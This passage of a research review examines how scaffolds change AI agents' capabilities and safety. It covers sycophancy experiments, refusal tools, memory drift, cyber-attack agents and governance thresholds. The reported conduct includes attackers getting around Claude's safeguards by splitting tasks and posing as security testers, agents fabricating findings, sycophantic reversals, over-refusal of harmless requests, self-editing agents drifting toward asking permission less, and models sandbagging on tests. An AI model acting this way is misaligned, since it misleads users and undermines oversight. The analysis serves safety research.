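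Some of that recovery may have come from the extra instruction, and the missing options cannot explain the remaining 40%. A company that used this scaffold to answer multiple-choice questions would still see the loss. But this loss does not show that map-reduce made the models more biased or less honest in general.

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five of the models the same questions with and without answer options, and no scaffold broke the questions into parts. Removing the options raised the share of unbiased answers from 94.3% to 99.2% but lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and scoring.

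Scoring alone can create a false finding. The program that extracted the answers could not read some of them, and the main analysis counted these as unsafe. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers were unreadable. Leaving them out shrinks the model's fall on the three multiple-choice tests from 14.7 points to 10.7. In an earlier version of the study, Gringras detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which produced unstable results and sometimes reversed the direction of an effect.

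### Sycophancy in opposite directions

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce had almost no effect on average, but the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points, and Llama 4's share rose by 18.8 points. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the main test, and the last two come from the separate experiment on answer formats, which used 70 sycophancy questions.

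| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | With options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

In the format experiment, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model with answer options, and Opus was the least sycophantic without them. A buyer who wanted the less sycophantic of the two could therefore choose either, depending on which format the test used.

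If map-reduce had in effect turned the questions into open-ended ones, that would explain why Llama 4's score under it is close to its open-ended score, but not why Opus got much worse when it should have improved. Gringras looked for an explanation in the parts each model had split the questions into. About half of Opus's sets of parts mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus resisted the user's opinion in only 18.7% of cases when its parts mentioned these things, compared with 46.0% when they didn't.

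Opus may have treated the user's politics as relevant information and passed it on, so several calls took it into account instead of one. The scaffold would then have given an existing tendency more chances to operate. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the questions that led Opus to mention politics might have been the ones on which it was most likely to agree anyway.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) makes the more general claim in its title. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In one condition, a simulated user then told the model it was wrong and asked it to reconsider. The models reversed 15.5% to 34% of their answers, mostly from correct to incorrect.

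The "scaffolding" here was only extra conversation turns, without tools or memory. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a disagreeing user, but the user's false claim probably mattered more than the number of turns. When the user only asked whether the model was sure, the model changed between 4% and 11% of its answers.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Jittham measures sycophancy by how much more often the models called reviews genuine, and reports an average increase of 12.8 points, but the results for the six models average 11.2. GPT-4.1's result is harder to explain. It first called 185 of the 200 reviews genuine and 15 fake, then reversed 31 answers under pressure. At most 15 of those could have changed from fake to genuine, so at least 16 changed from genuine to fake. The number called genuine therefore could not have risen, yet the reported share rose from 92.5%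 to 96.5%. These figures are consistent only if the model's first answers differed noticeably between the two conditions.

The claim that more capable models are more susceptible has little support either. In two of the three pairs of models from the same company, the reasoning model shifted less than the other. The remaining finding, that models often give way when someone contradicts them, is plausible and fairly familiar. An agent that asks for feedback many times has more chances to give way, but Gringras found no general increase in sycophancy from scaffolds, and the critic reduced it slightly, by 2.1 points.

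### Instructions that change what an agent does

Gringras also varied the instructions while keeping the number of calls at four per answer, which is a cleaner test of whether a scaffold can change an agent's dispositions. The mildest instructions added no strong demands, while the strongest told the model to search aggressively for bias or for common misconceptions.

The mild version changed accuracy on the bias test by less than 4 points for every model. The aggressive search for bias lowered accuracy for all six, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. The models had become too cautious, and more often replied that it was impossible to tell who had done something when the passage made it clear. The search for misconceptions raised accuracy on the truthfulness test, by 18.7 points for Llama 4 and 0.4 for Opus.

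These are changes in the agent's disposition, because the agent answered the same questions differently with the same weights and the same number of calls. "Safer" is too simple a description, because an instruction to avoid bias made the agents worse at reading a plain statement, and the models differed greatly in how strongly they reacted to the instruction.

A scaffold can give an agent a new way to refuse as well as new instructions. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a system in which the model plans, checks, and then acts or refuses. Before using a tool, the model can write down whether the action might cause harm, expose private data or be impossible to undo. It can then call a refusal tool, which ends the task and records the reason.

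Agarwal and colleagues added this scaffold to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without retraining them and gave them tasks from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. GPT-4o's average harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07 and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06. Both refused over 90% of the harmful requests, up from zero, but the zero is partly because the original agents had no refusal tool. GPT-5's low initial harm score suggests that it often declined or failed in some other way. The harm scores are the better comparison, and they show a large improvement for GPT-4o and a modest one for GPT-5.

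With the scaffold, refusals of harmless requests rose to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5. On the harmful tasks they did not refuse, the agents also completed more of the work than before, scoring 0.67 and 0.57 respectively. The most likely reason is that the refusal tool removed the tasks they would have abandoned or done badly, leaving those in which they detected no harm. A safety check like this makes harmful actions less frequent, but it cannot help when the model does not detect the harm.

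Three small open models also used MOSAIC, but Agarwal and colleagues retrained them to work in it, so the results reflect changes to both the scaffold and the weights. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless requests before retraining and 19% afterward, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

The separate safety check seems to have mattered for Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers trained it with the refusal tool but without the check, it refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 87%. Another small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, used the check on only 0.1% of its turns and still refused 89%, so a model can also learn to decide whether to refuse in its ordinary reasoning.

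### Drift in agents that remember

An agent with external memory can change its behaviour for months without any change to its weights. Since 2025, researchers have used "misevolution" to describe when an agent that learns from its own experience becomes less safe.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent with an empty memory approves 10% of refund requests that it should reject. It records each decision and consults earlier ones when a new request arrives. If s is the share of earlier requests that it approved, let its chance of approving the next one be a + bs. Over time the share tends towards

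s* = a / (1 − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the agent drifts from approving 10% of unjustified requests to approving half. If it gives less weight to precedent, with b = 0.5, it settles at 20%. A test before release would measure 10% in both cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's growing record of supposed software faults in the AI Village is a real example of this kind of feedback, although it concerned competence more than safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call such states path-dependent and point out that a questionnaire cannot detect them because it starts each time with an empty history. They also report that once a jailbreak has succeeded, a model usually keeps doing what its developers trained it not to do. A scaffold that saved the conversation and reloaded it the next day could extend this behavior beyond one session.

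Agents that edit their own scaffolds could drift for another reason. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps changes that raise a score. If asking a person for permission slows the agent down and the score rewards only finished tasks, the search will tend to favour versions that ask less often. This can happen without any person or any version of the agent intending it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers saw no harmful behaviour, but it worked on programming tasks in an isolated environment, where it had few opportunities to harm anyone.

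Drift in written memory is at least easier to reverse than drift in weights. In the refund example, deleting the old decisions would bring the agent back to 10%, and a manager who read them might notice that approvals were rising. That supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that readable agents are easier to oversee. But a manager who reviewed approvals one at a time could find each reasonable, since each would follow the precedents before it. And in a system like SIA, which trains the model as well as rewriting its scaffold, deleting the notes would not undo the changes to the weights.

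## Evidence from cyber security

Most of the experiments so far used harmless tasks, such as repairing software or playing puzzle games. Researchers have tested agents' ability to do serious harm most fully in cyber security. According to CSIS, AI threats have developed faster there than in biology or nuclear weapons because cyberattacks take place entirely on computers and because training favours skills that are easy to check.

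Every successful cyber security agent has needed both a capable model and a scaffold. One way to judge which contributed more in each case is to ask whether a weaker model would have crossed the same capability threshold with the better scaffold.

### Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite

Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team for finding security flaws, reported that an agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team and Google DeepMind had built the agent by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro tools that included a code browser and a debugger, which runs a program and shows what happens inside it. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

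People had narrowed the agent's search by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code, discarding the trivial ones, and asking it to look for related flaws that a change might have left unfixed. They thought this suited current models better than an open-ended search. They also supplied a version of SQLite with extra internal checks, which turned the hidden error into a visible crash.

The agent's first test failed because its copy of SQLite lacked a component, so it searched the code for a substitute and wrote a new test. It described the flaw only vaguely until the program crashed, then explained it clearly and accurately. A model that could only read the code might well have stopped at a vague suspicion.

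Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep as an example of a capability gained from the system around a model, but they acknowledge the objection that such demonstrations used frontier or near-frontier models. Gemini 1.5 Pro also seemed to have more knowledge of SQLite than the Big Sleep researchers did, and that knowledge didn't come from a tool. The tools were very useful to a strong model, but this gives no reason to think a much weaker one would have succeeded with them.

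The line was also fairly low. Project Zero failed to find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs. But the team thought a fuzzer designed for a particular program would probably find flaws at least as well as its agent.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built an attack scaffold around Claude Code and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

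The work was divided roughly as follows.

| Part | Main work |
|---|---|
| Human operators | Choosing targets, approving each escalation, deciding which data to take |
| Framework | Keeping track of the attack, moving it from one phase to the next, combining results across sessions |
| Claude | Exploring networks, finding and testing weaknesses, sorting stolen data, writing records |

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. But the percentage measures effort, and the operators still made most of the strategic decisions. It is also unclear how much of the planning came from the framework's code, because Anthropic says Claude split the attacks into tasks for other copies of itself.

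The framework relied mainly on standard, freely available security tools. Anthropic concludes that cyber capabilities increasingly come from orchestrating ordinary resources and less from technical innovation. The evidence for this is good on scale, since the framework pursued several targets at once and made multiple requests per second at its peak. It is weaker on skill, because the framework needed a leading model to choose among the tools and interpret their output.

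The framework also got around Claude's safety training. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. In the previous section's terms, the operators changed the text the model read without changing its dispositions. A scaffold can therefore help an attacker cross a threshold by hiding the purpose of the work, even if it adds no skill.

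Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims carefully. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Nobody has published a test of whether a weaker model could have broken in with the same framework, and Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. But even with a leading model, the group succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets. A weaker model would probably have produced more false reports and fewer break-ins, although the group might still have used it to break into a poorly defended organisation.

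### AISLE's tests of small models

The strongest claim for scaffolding came in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort replied that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis, and that a company's advantage lies in its system rather than its model. Fort has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which runs a rival system for finding flaws. Anthropic sells access to models, so it has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

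Fort gave eight models a faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system, the source of one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. All eight detected the flaw in a single call without tools, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. Results varied more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. GPT-OSS-120B worked out the whole problem and Kimi K2 worked out part of it, but Qwen3 32B classified the code as sound.

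Fort gave the models a lot of help. He had already picked out the relevant code from a very large system and explained what it did and which values came from outside. Some prompts also hinted at the kind of error to consider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* raises this objection, and a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares Fort's test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding it in the haystack. Fort says his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

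A reader then found that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on each version, and published the results. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only GPT-OSS-120B made no mistakes. Three correct answers on the corrected code are too few to show that it is reliable, since a model that raised false alarms 60% of the time would still get all three right about 6% of the time. It also reported a serious flaw in a short, harmless program in another of Fort's tests.

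False alarms matter more as the search gets wider. Suppose one function in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound functions. It would raise nearly 6,700 false alarms for each real flaw. Corrected code is an unusually hard test because it closely resembles the faulty version, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be lower. But even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms for each real flaw.

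A scaffold can remove many false positives by running the program, as Big Sleep did, if the model can write a test that triggers the flaw. Fort did not give the small models tools or a loop, so his experiment leaves out the part of the scaffold that would matter most. He also asked several models how they would turn the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack within a tight limit on space. None found Mythos's method, but some proposed plausible alternatives, which Fort did not try. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that AISLE and a second group of testers left open the possibility that Mythos is better at building usable attacks.

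The record of AISLE's own product is better evidence for its system than Fort's experiments with small models. Fort reports over 180 externally confirmed flaws in more than 30 projects. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he distinguishes this record from his "toy experiments with tiny models". AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the record does not show that small models could have done the same work.

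A weaker model can therefore meet a capability threshold if the threshold is recognising a fairly simple flaw in code that someone has already selected. To find out whether it could match Mythos over a whole operating system, researchers would have to give both models the same code, scaffold and budget, and count false reports as well as discoveries.

### The UK's 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a similar comparison for network attacks. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms.

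AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a simulated attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later version of its weights) finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10.

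Soon after Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it had done so in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10.

Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos had been equally good, all three complete runs would have come from Mythos by chance about one time in ten. The same calculation for the newer version's six complete runs gives about one time in 185. The difference between Opus and the newer Mythos is therefore very unlikely to be luck, though the improvement from three to six between the Mythos versions could be.

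Opus and Mythos had the same budget of 100 million tokens per attempt and very similar, if not identical, scaffolds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used one ReAct-style loop with context compaction for all the models in its main experiments. It reused AISI's data from the simulated attack and describes AISI's protocol as closely matching its own. The gap between Opus and Mythos is therefore most likely due to the models themselves.

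AISI's narrower tasks, which test one skill at a time, support the same conclusion. In February 2026, AISI estimated that leading models' 80% time horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI used a simple scaffold and limited every model to 2.5 million tokens, so most of that growth probably came from the models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the trend.

### What larger budgets added

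Larger token budgets also raised scores. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI gave older and newer models up to 50 million tokens per task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

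In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 60% would take about 48 times as many tokens, or 2.4 billion. With Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens cost about $85, so an attempt would cost about $2,000, which a well-funded group could easily afford.

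But the gains do not continue indefinitely, and they depend on the model. In AISI's tests, older models gained less from large budgets than newer ones with the same type of scaffold. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the contributions of model and scaffold, but takes this as a sign that the ability to use a large budget depends largely on the model. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, performance eventually levels off for models from every period, and models trained with more computation score higher at any budget. MIRI estimates that making up for a tenfold reduction in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation during use. Larger models also gain more from each token on long, hard tasks, the tasks that matter most here.

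AISI's comparison varied the model but kept the scaffold simple, so it doesn't show how far Opus 4.6 would have got with the best possible scaffold. AISI says its simple scaffold understates what models can do on the narrower tasks. Still, Opus completed only half the steps on average, so a scaffold would have to add a lot for it to finish the attack. A better scaffold might have taken Opus further, but it seems less likely that Opus would have matched the newer Mythos.

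### Open models on the same test

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of the models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so even a large token budget did not bring the open models up to the level of Mythos.

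AISI did not adjust its scaffold to suit the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It could not tell whether they stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might help a model sustain a plan by keeping a clearer record of the attack, but it would do less for a model that lacked a skill unless the scaffold contained that skill.

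Cheap models also allow many more attempts for the same money. A full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19, and the price of one Opus 4.6 run would pay for 71 of them. If each DeepSeek run had a 1% chance of finishing the attack, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded, but ten test runs would probably all fail. If DeepSeek never gets past a certain step, the extra runs achieve nothing. Repeated attempts would also be riskier against a real company, whose security staff might notice the early failures and close the way in.

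## Safety rules that test the model and not the system

AISI ran its cyber tests with a simple scaffold, but someone who wants to misuse a model can write a better one. Anyone who bases a safety rule on such a test has to decide which scaffold to assume and who must retest the model when a better one appears.

Most current rules focus more on the model than on the scaffold. Goemans and colleagues call this approach model-level governance. Under it, the developer tests what a model can do before releasing it, protects the weights from theft and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.

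Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that lawmakers focused on training because a large training run needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, which officials can track, and because its size roughly predicts how capable the model will be. Only a few large companies can afford such a run, so a rule about training doesn't affect anyone else. Regulators can't track scaffolds in the same way or use their size to predict capability, and a rule about scaffolds would affect far more than a few large companies.

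### Thresholds based on training computation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that the Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. In the United States, an executive order by President Biden used a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it.

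Caputo expects the EU's threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials cannot examine every model and will use the threshold to decide which ones to look at. He also thinks the Act's wording is becoming outdated, since it refers to "models" when systems and agents may become more important sources of risk. Part of his case rests on reports that larger training runs were bringing smaller improvements, though he acknowledges that some people dispute those reports. But scaffolds are a problem for these thresholds whether or not the gains from training have slowed.

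A threshold based on training does not measure improvements from scaffolding. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-3.5 falls below the EU's line and GPT-4 above it, yet GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold scored higher than GPT-4 on HumanEval. This is only one programming test, so it does not show that the two were equally dangerous.

Goemans and colleagues also count California's SB 53 and a New York law among the rules that focus on what frontier developers build and release, but they classify SB 53's whistleblower protection as governance beyond the model.

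### When a customer builds the scaffold

The European Commission's guidelines distinguish modifying a model from building it into a product. Someone who modifies a model takes on a model developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

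A scaffold uses no training computation, so by this test a customer who writes one does not become responsible for a new model, however much capability the scaffold adds. The customer may still have duties as the provider of an AI system. The principle seems to concern changes to the model itself, though a lawyer could argue that a powerful scaffold significantly changes what the model can do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

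The one-third test fits poorly with measured scaffold gains. Under the guidelines, a training run that adds 40% to a model's computation would normally create new duties, but a scaffold such as LATS would not, even when it helps as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

The model's original developer has more to do. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but developers who sign it commit to considering the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

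Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues list several possible grounds, including access to new tools, more computation per answer and a material change in how people build the model into systems. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

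A customer's scaffold can therefore create work for the developer without making the customer responsible for the model. This works only if the developer finds out about the scaffold. The Code suggests monitoring software repositories, public forums and social media, which might reveal a popular open scaffold but probably not one that criminals keep private. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002's scaffold only after the group had started using it. If the group had downloaded an open model and run it on its own computers, the model's developer might never have found out.

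### Which scaffold a test should use

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as scaffolding, tools, prompts and further training. These methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. The Code does not prescribe a scaffold for the tests.

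This wording can cover new techniques, but two conscientious testers could follow it and report very different results. The choice of scaffold would hardly matter for software repairs, where simple and elaborate scaffolds often perform about equally well, but it changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own safety frameworks, which Goemans and colleagues describe as focused on assessing and reducing risks before release. Developers typically try to anticipate later improvements when they test, but they cannot predict every way people will use a model. Goemans and colleagues think the most a model could ever do is becoming too hard to determine. Developers increasingly ask instead what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time.

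For example, testers might give three programmers $20,000 and two months to build the best attack scaffold they can. CSIS similarly recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, because each starts with different skills and equipment. Specifying the attacker makes the question easier to answer, but the answer can quickly become outdated. Once the programmers' scaffold is public, a novice can download it and skip the two months of work.

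### Gains that do not come from the base model

Goemans and colleagues use "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from advances in the base model, and divide them into three types:

- Inference gain comes from using more computation for each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow further training. Google's Big Sleep is an example.
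- Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers do not have. A government might give a model classified information about undisclosed software flaws.

Few people can obtain classified data, whereas anyone with enough money can buy more computation and anyone with the skill can write a scaffold. Asset gain therefore weakens tests only for the few actors that hold such assets. It is also the hardest kind of gain to measure. Goemans and colleagues argue that it could be large, citing the survey by Davidson and colleagues for gains from specialised data equivalent to 1,000 times more training computation. The survey's caution about very high figures applies here too.

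Scaffolds spread more freely than the weights of a closed model. Building a good one may take expertise and many trial runs, but once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it. The copied scaffold still needs a model, so a company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can close the account of a customer who misuses the model, if it can recognise the misuse. It loses this control if it publishes the weights.

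Goemans and colleagues want to keep model-level rules and add others. The table summarises their main proposals and the difficulties they see.

| What the rules would govern | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | A company whose agent far exceeds its base model tests the agent and adds safeguards | Finding the few relevant companies among a very large number |
| Companies | Staff review a new scaffold for possible misuse before release | Open models and scattered developers escape, and reviews can become a formality |
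| Agents | Each agent has an identifier and limits on what it can access | Tests of how agents interact are still poor |
| Cloud services | The provider checks customers' identities and looks for signs of misuse | Privacy law, cost, and misuse that looks like ordinary heavy use |

They also recommend making society harder to harm. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders, which would help no matter which model or scaffold an attacker used.

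### The case for concentrating on the model

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what a scaffold can achieve, as Big Sleep's reliance on a strong model suggests. If this is generally true, regulators should focus mostly on the few companies that make strong models.

One reply to the objection that the most capable systems still need a frontier model is that more people will be able to do serious harm as accessible systems improve. This is a good reason to care about scaffolds, but it addresses how many people can build a dangerous system, while the objection is about how dangerous the best system can be. The reply also needs evidence that cheaper models in good scaffolds cross thresholds that matter, and the cyber tests provide this only for fairly limited tasks.

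Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, and rules for other companies' systems would move some responsibility away from model developers such as DeepMind. But rules for cloud services would also apply to Google, so self-interest alone does not explain the proposals.

Regulating every deployment would be impractical. Companies build language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents from the same models, and Goemans and colleagues agree that most of these products do not advance what AI can do. Making every app developer test whether its product could help someone make biological weapons would cost a lot and reveal very little. Goemans and colleagues would instead focus on systems that are much more capable than their base models, especially in programming, machine-learning research and cyber security.

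Someone has to test a system to discover that it is much more capable than its base model. A rule that applied only to such systems would need an easier way to identify them, such as their position on public benchmarks, but a private attack scaffold would not appear there. Overlapping rules could also spread regulators' limited resources too thinly. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may prove unworkable, but think it would be unwise to wait until model-level rules have clearly failed.

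### The safety margin

A developer can also allow for unknown scaffolds by building a safety margin into the test. In METR's (2024) example protocol for testing autonomous AI systems, testers measure a model's score, add an allowance for later improvements and compare the total with the limit. Under the Code, the margin must also account for the chance that the tests missed some of the model's ability.

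Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of dangerous skills, and its model scores 40%. If the company adds 10 points to allow for scaffolding and tools, the adjusted score is 50%, and it can release the model with its existing safeguards. If it adds 20 points or more, the model reaches the threshold and needs the stronger safeguards.

Allowances of 10 and 25 points are close to the gains in METR's GPT-4 experiments, where OpenAI's further training raised the success rate from 5% to 30% and scaffold design then raised it to 38%. A company might choose 10 points if it expects only better scaffolds, or 25 if it fears that thieves will steal the weights and train the model further.

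Neither figure transfers easily to a new model. OpenAI's training taught a raw text predictor to follow instructions, which a finished product can already do. On the other hand, METR tried only some of the available techniques, and the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which developers may have done less to improve.

The estimate also depends on how testers apply a gain measured on one model to another with a different starting score. They could assume that the gain adds the same number of points, removes the same share of failures, or multiplies the odds (successes divided by failures) by the same factor. The table applies each method to the model that scores 40%.

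| Method | Gain like METR's scaffold work | Gain like OpenAI's training |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points | 48% | 65% |
| Same share of failures removed | 47% | 56% |
| Same multiplication of the odds | 49% | 84% |

With the scaffold gain, the model stays well below the 60% limit under all three methods. With the training gain, it stays below the limit under one method and exceeds it under the other two, so people who agree on the evidence could still disagree about whether the model has crossed the limit.

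Random error in the measured score reduces the margin further. If the score's 95% interval runs from 34% to 46%, a cautious tester would start from 46%, and an allowance of 14 points would be enough to reach the limit. Under METR's protocol, if a safety case requires 95% confidence, testers must repeat the tasks until the whole interval is below the limit, or else treat the model as above it.

The allowance should also depend on how long the test result has to stay valid. Suppose better scaffolds add 1.5 points a month. A company that tests again after six months needs an allowance of 9 points, which would bring the model to 49%. A company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, and after two years the same trend would add 36 points and bring the model to 76%. Repeated testing can therefore partly replace a large allowance, but only while the company can still withdraw the model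 or add safeguards.

If a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly, an ordinary safety margin can't account for the ability it hides, which could be of any size. Testers therefore have to look for this behaviour separately. Samwald and colleagues include it in their definition of deception.

### What evidence could set the allowance

In 2024, METR offered only a very conservative rule for matching scores to safeguards, because it had no overall rule that it felt able to defend. It said that a model with a time horizon below one hour on its test seemed unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in training computation.

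In work for SaferAI, a risk assessment organisation, Eli and Joel tried to forecast improvements after training. They extended the analysis by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how quickly compute-equivalent gains grow. Their estimates were very rough, with many uninformed guesses, and they concluded that the available data were insufficient.

One of Eli and Joel's main uncertainties is how well different improvements combine. If a better prompt is worth 3 times the training computation and a search tool is worth 4 times, the combination might be worth 12 times, or little more than 4 if both mostly fix the same failures. They recommend experimenting with combinations and testing dangerous abilities instead of an ill-defined "average task".

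Goemans and colleagues think inference gain is the most predictable kind of gain, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance. In AISI's example from the cyber tests, a larger token budget added 25 points. A company that had tested only with the smaller budget would have needed an allowance of the full 25 points to cover this gain. Testing with the larger budget would have let it measure the gain directly and keep the allowance for future improvements.

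A new scaffold is harder to predict because it may depend on an idea nobody has had yet. Testers could still learn from past gains by keeping old models and retesting each one a year after its release with the best scaffold then available. If ten models gained 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 24 points, an allowance of 10 points would have been enough for eight of them, and 25 points for all ten.

Such a record would be much better than a guess, although ten models are too few to show how often very large gains occur, and future models may benefit more than past ones. To choose an allowance, someone would still have to decide whether being wrong about two models in ten is acceptable, which depends on how much harm those two could do and what would be lost by delaying the other eight.
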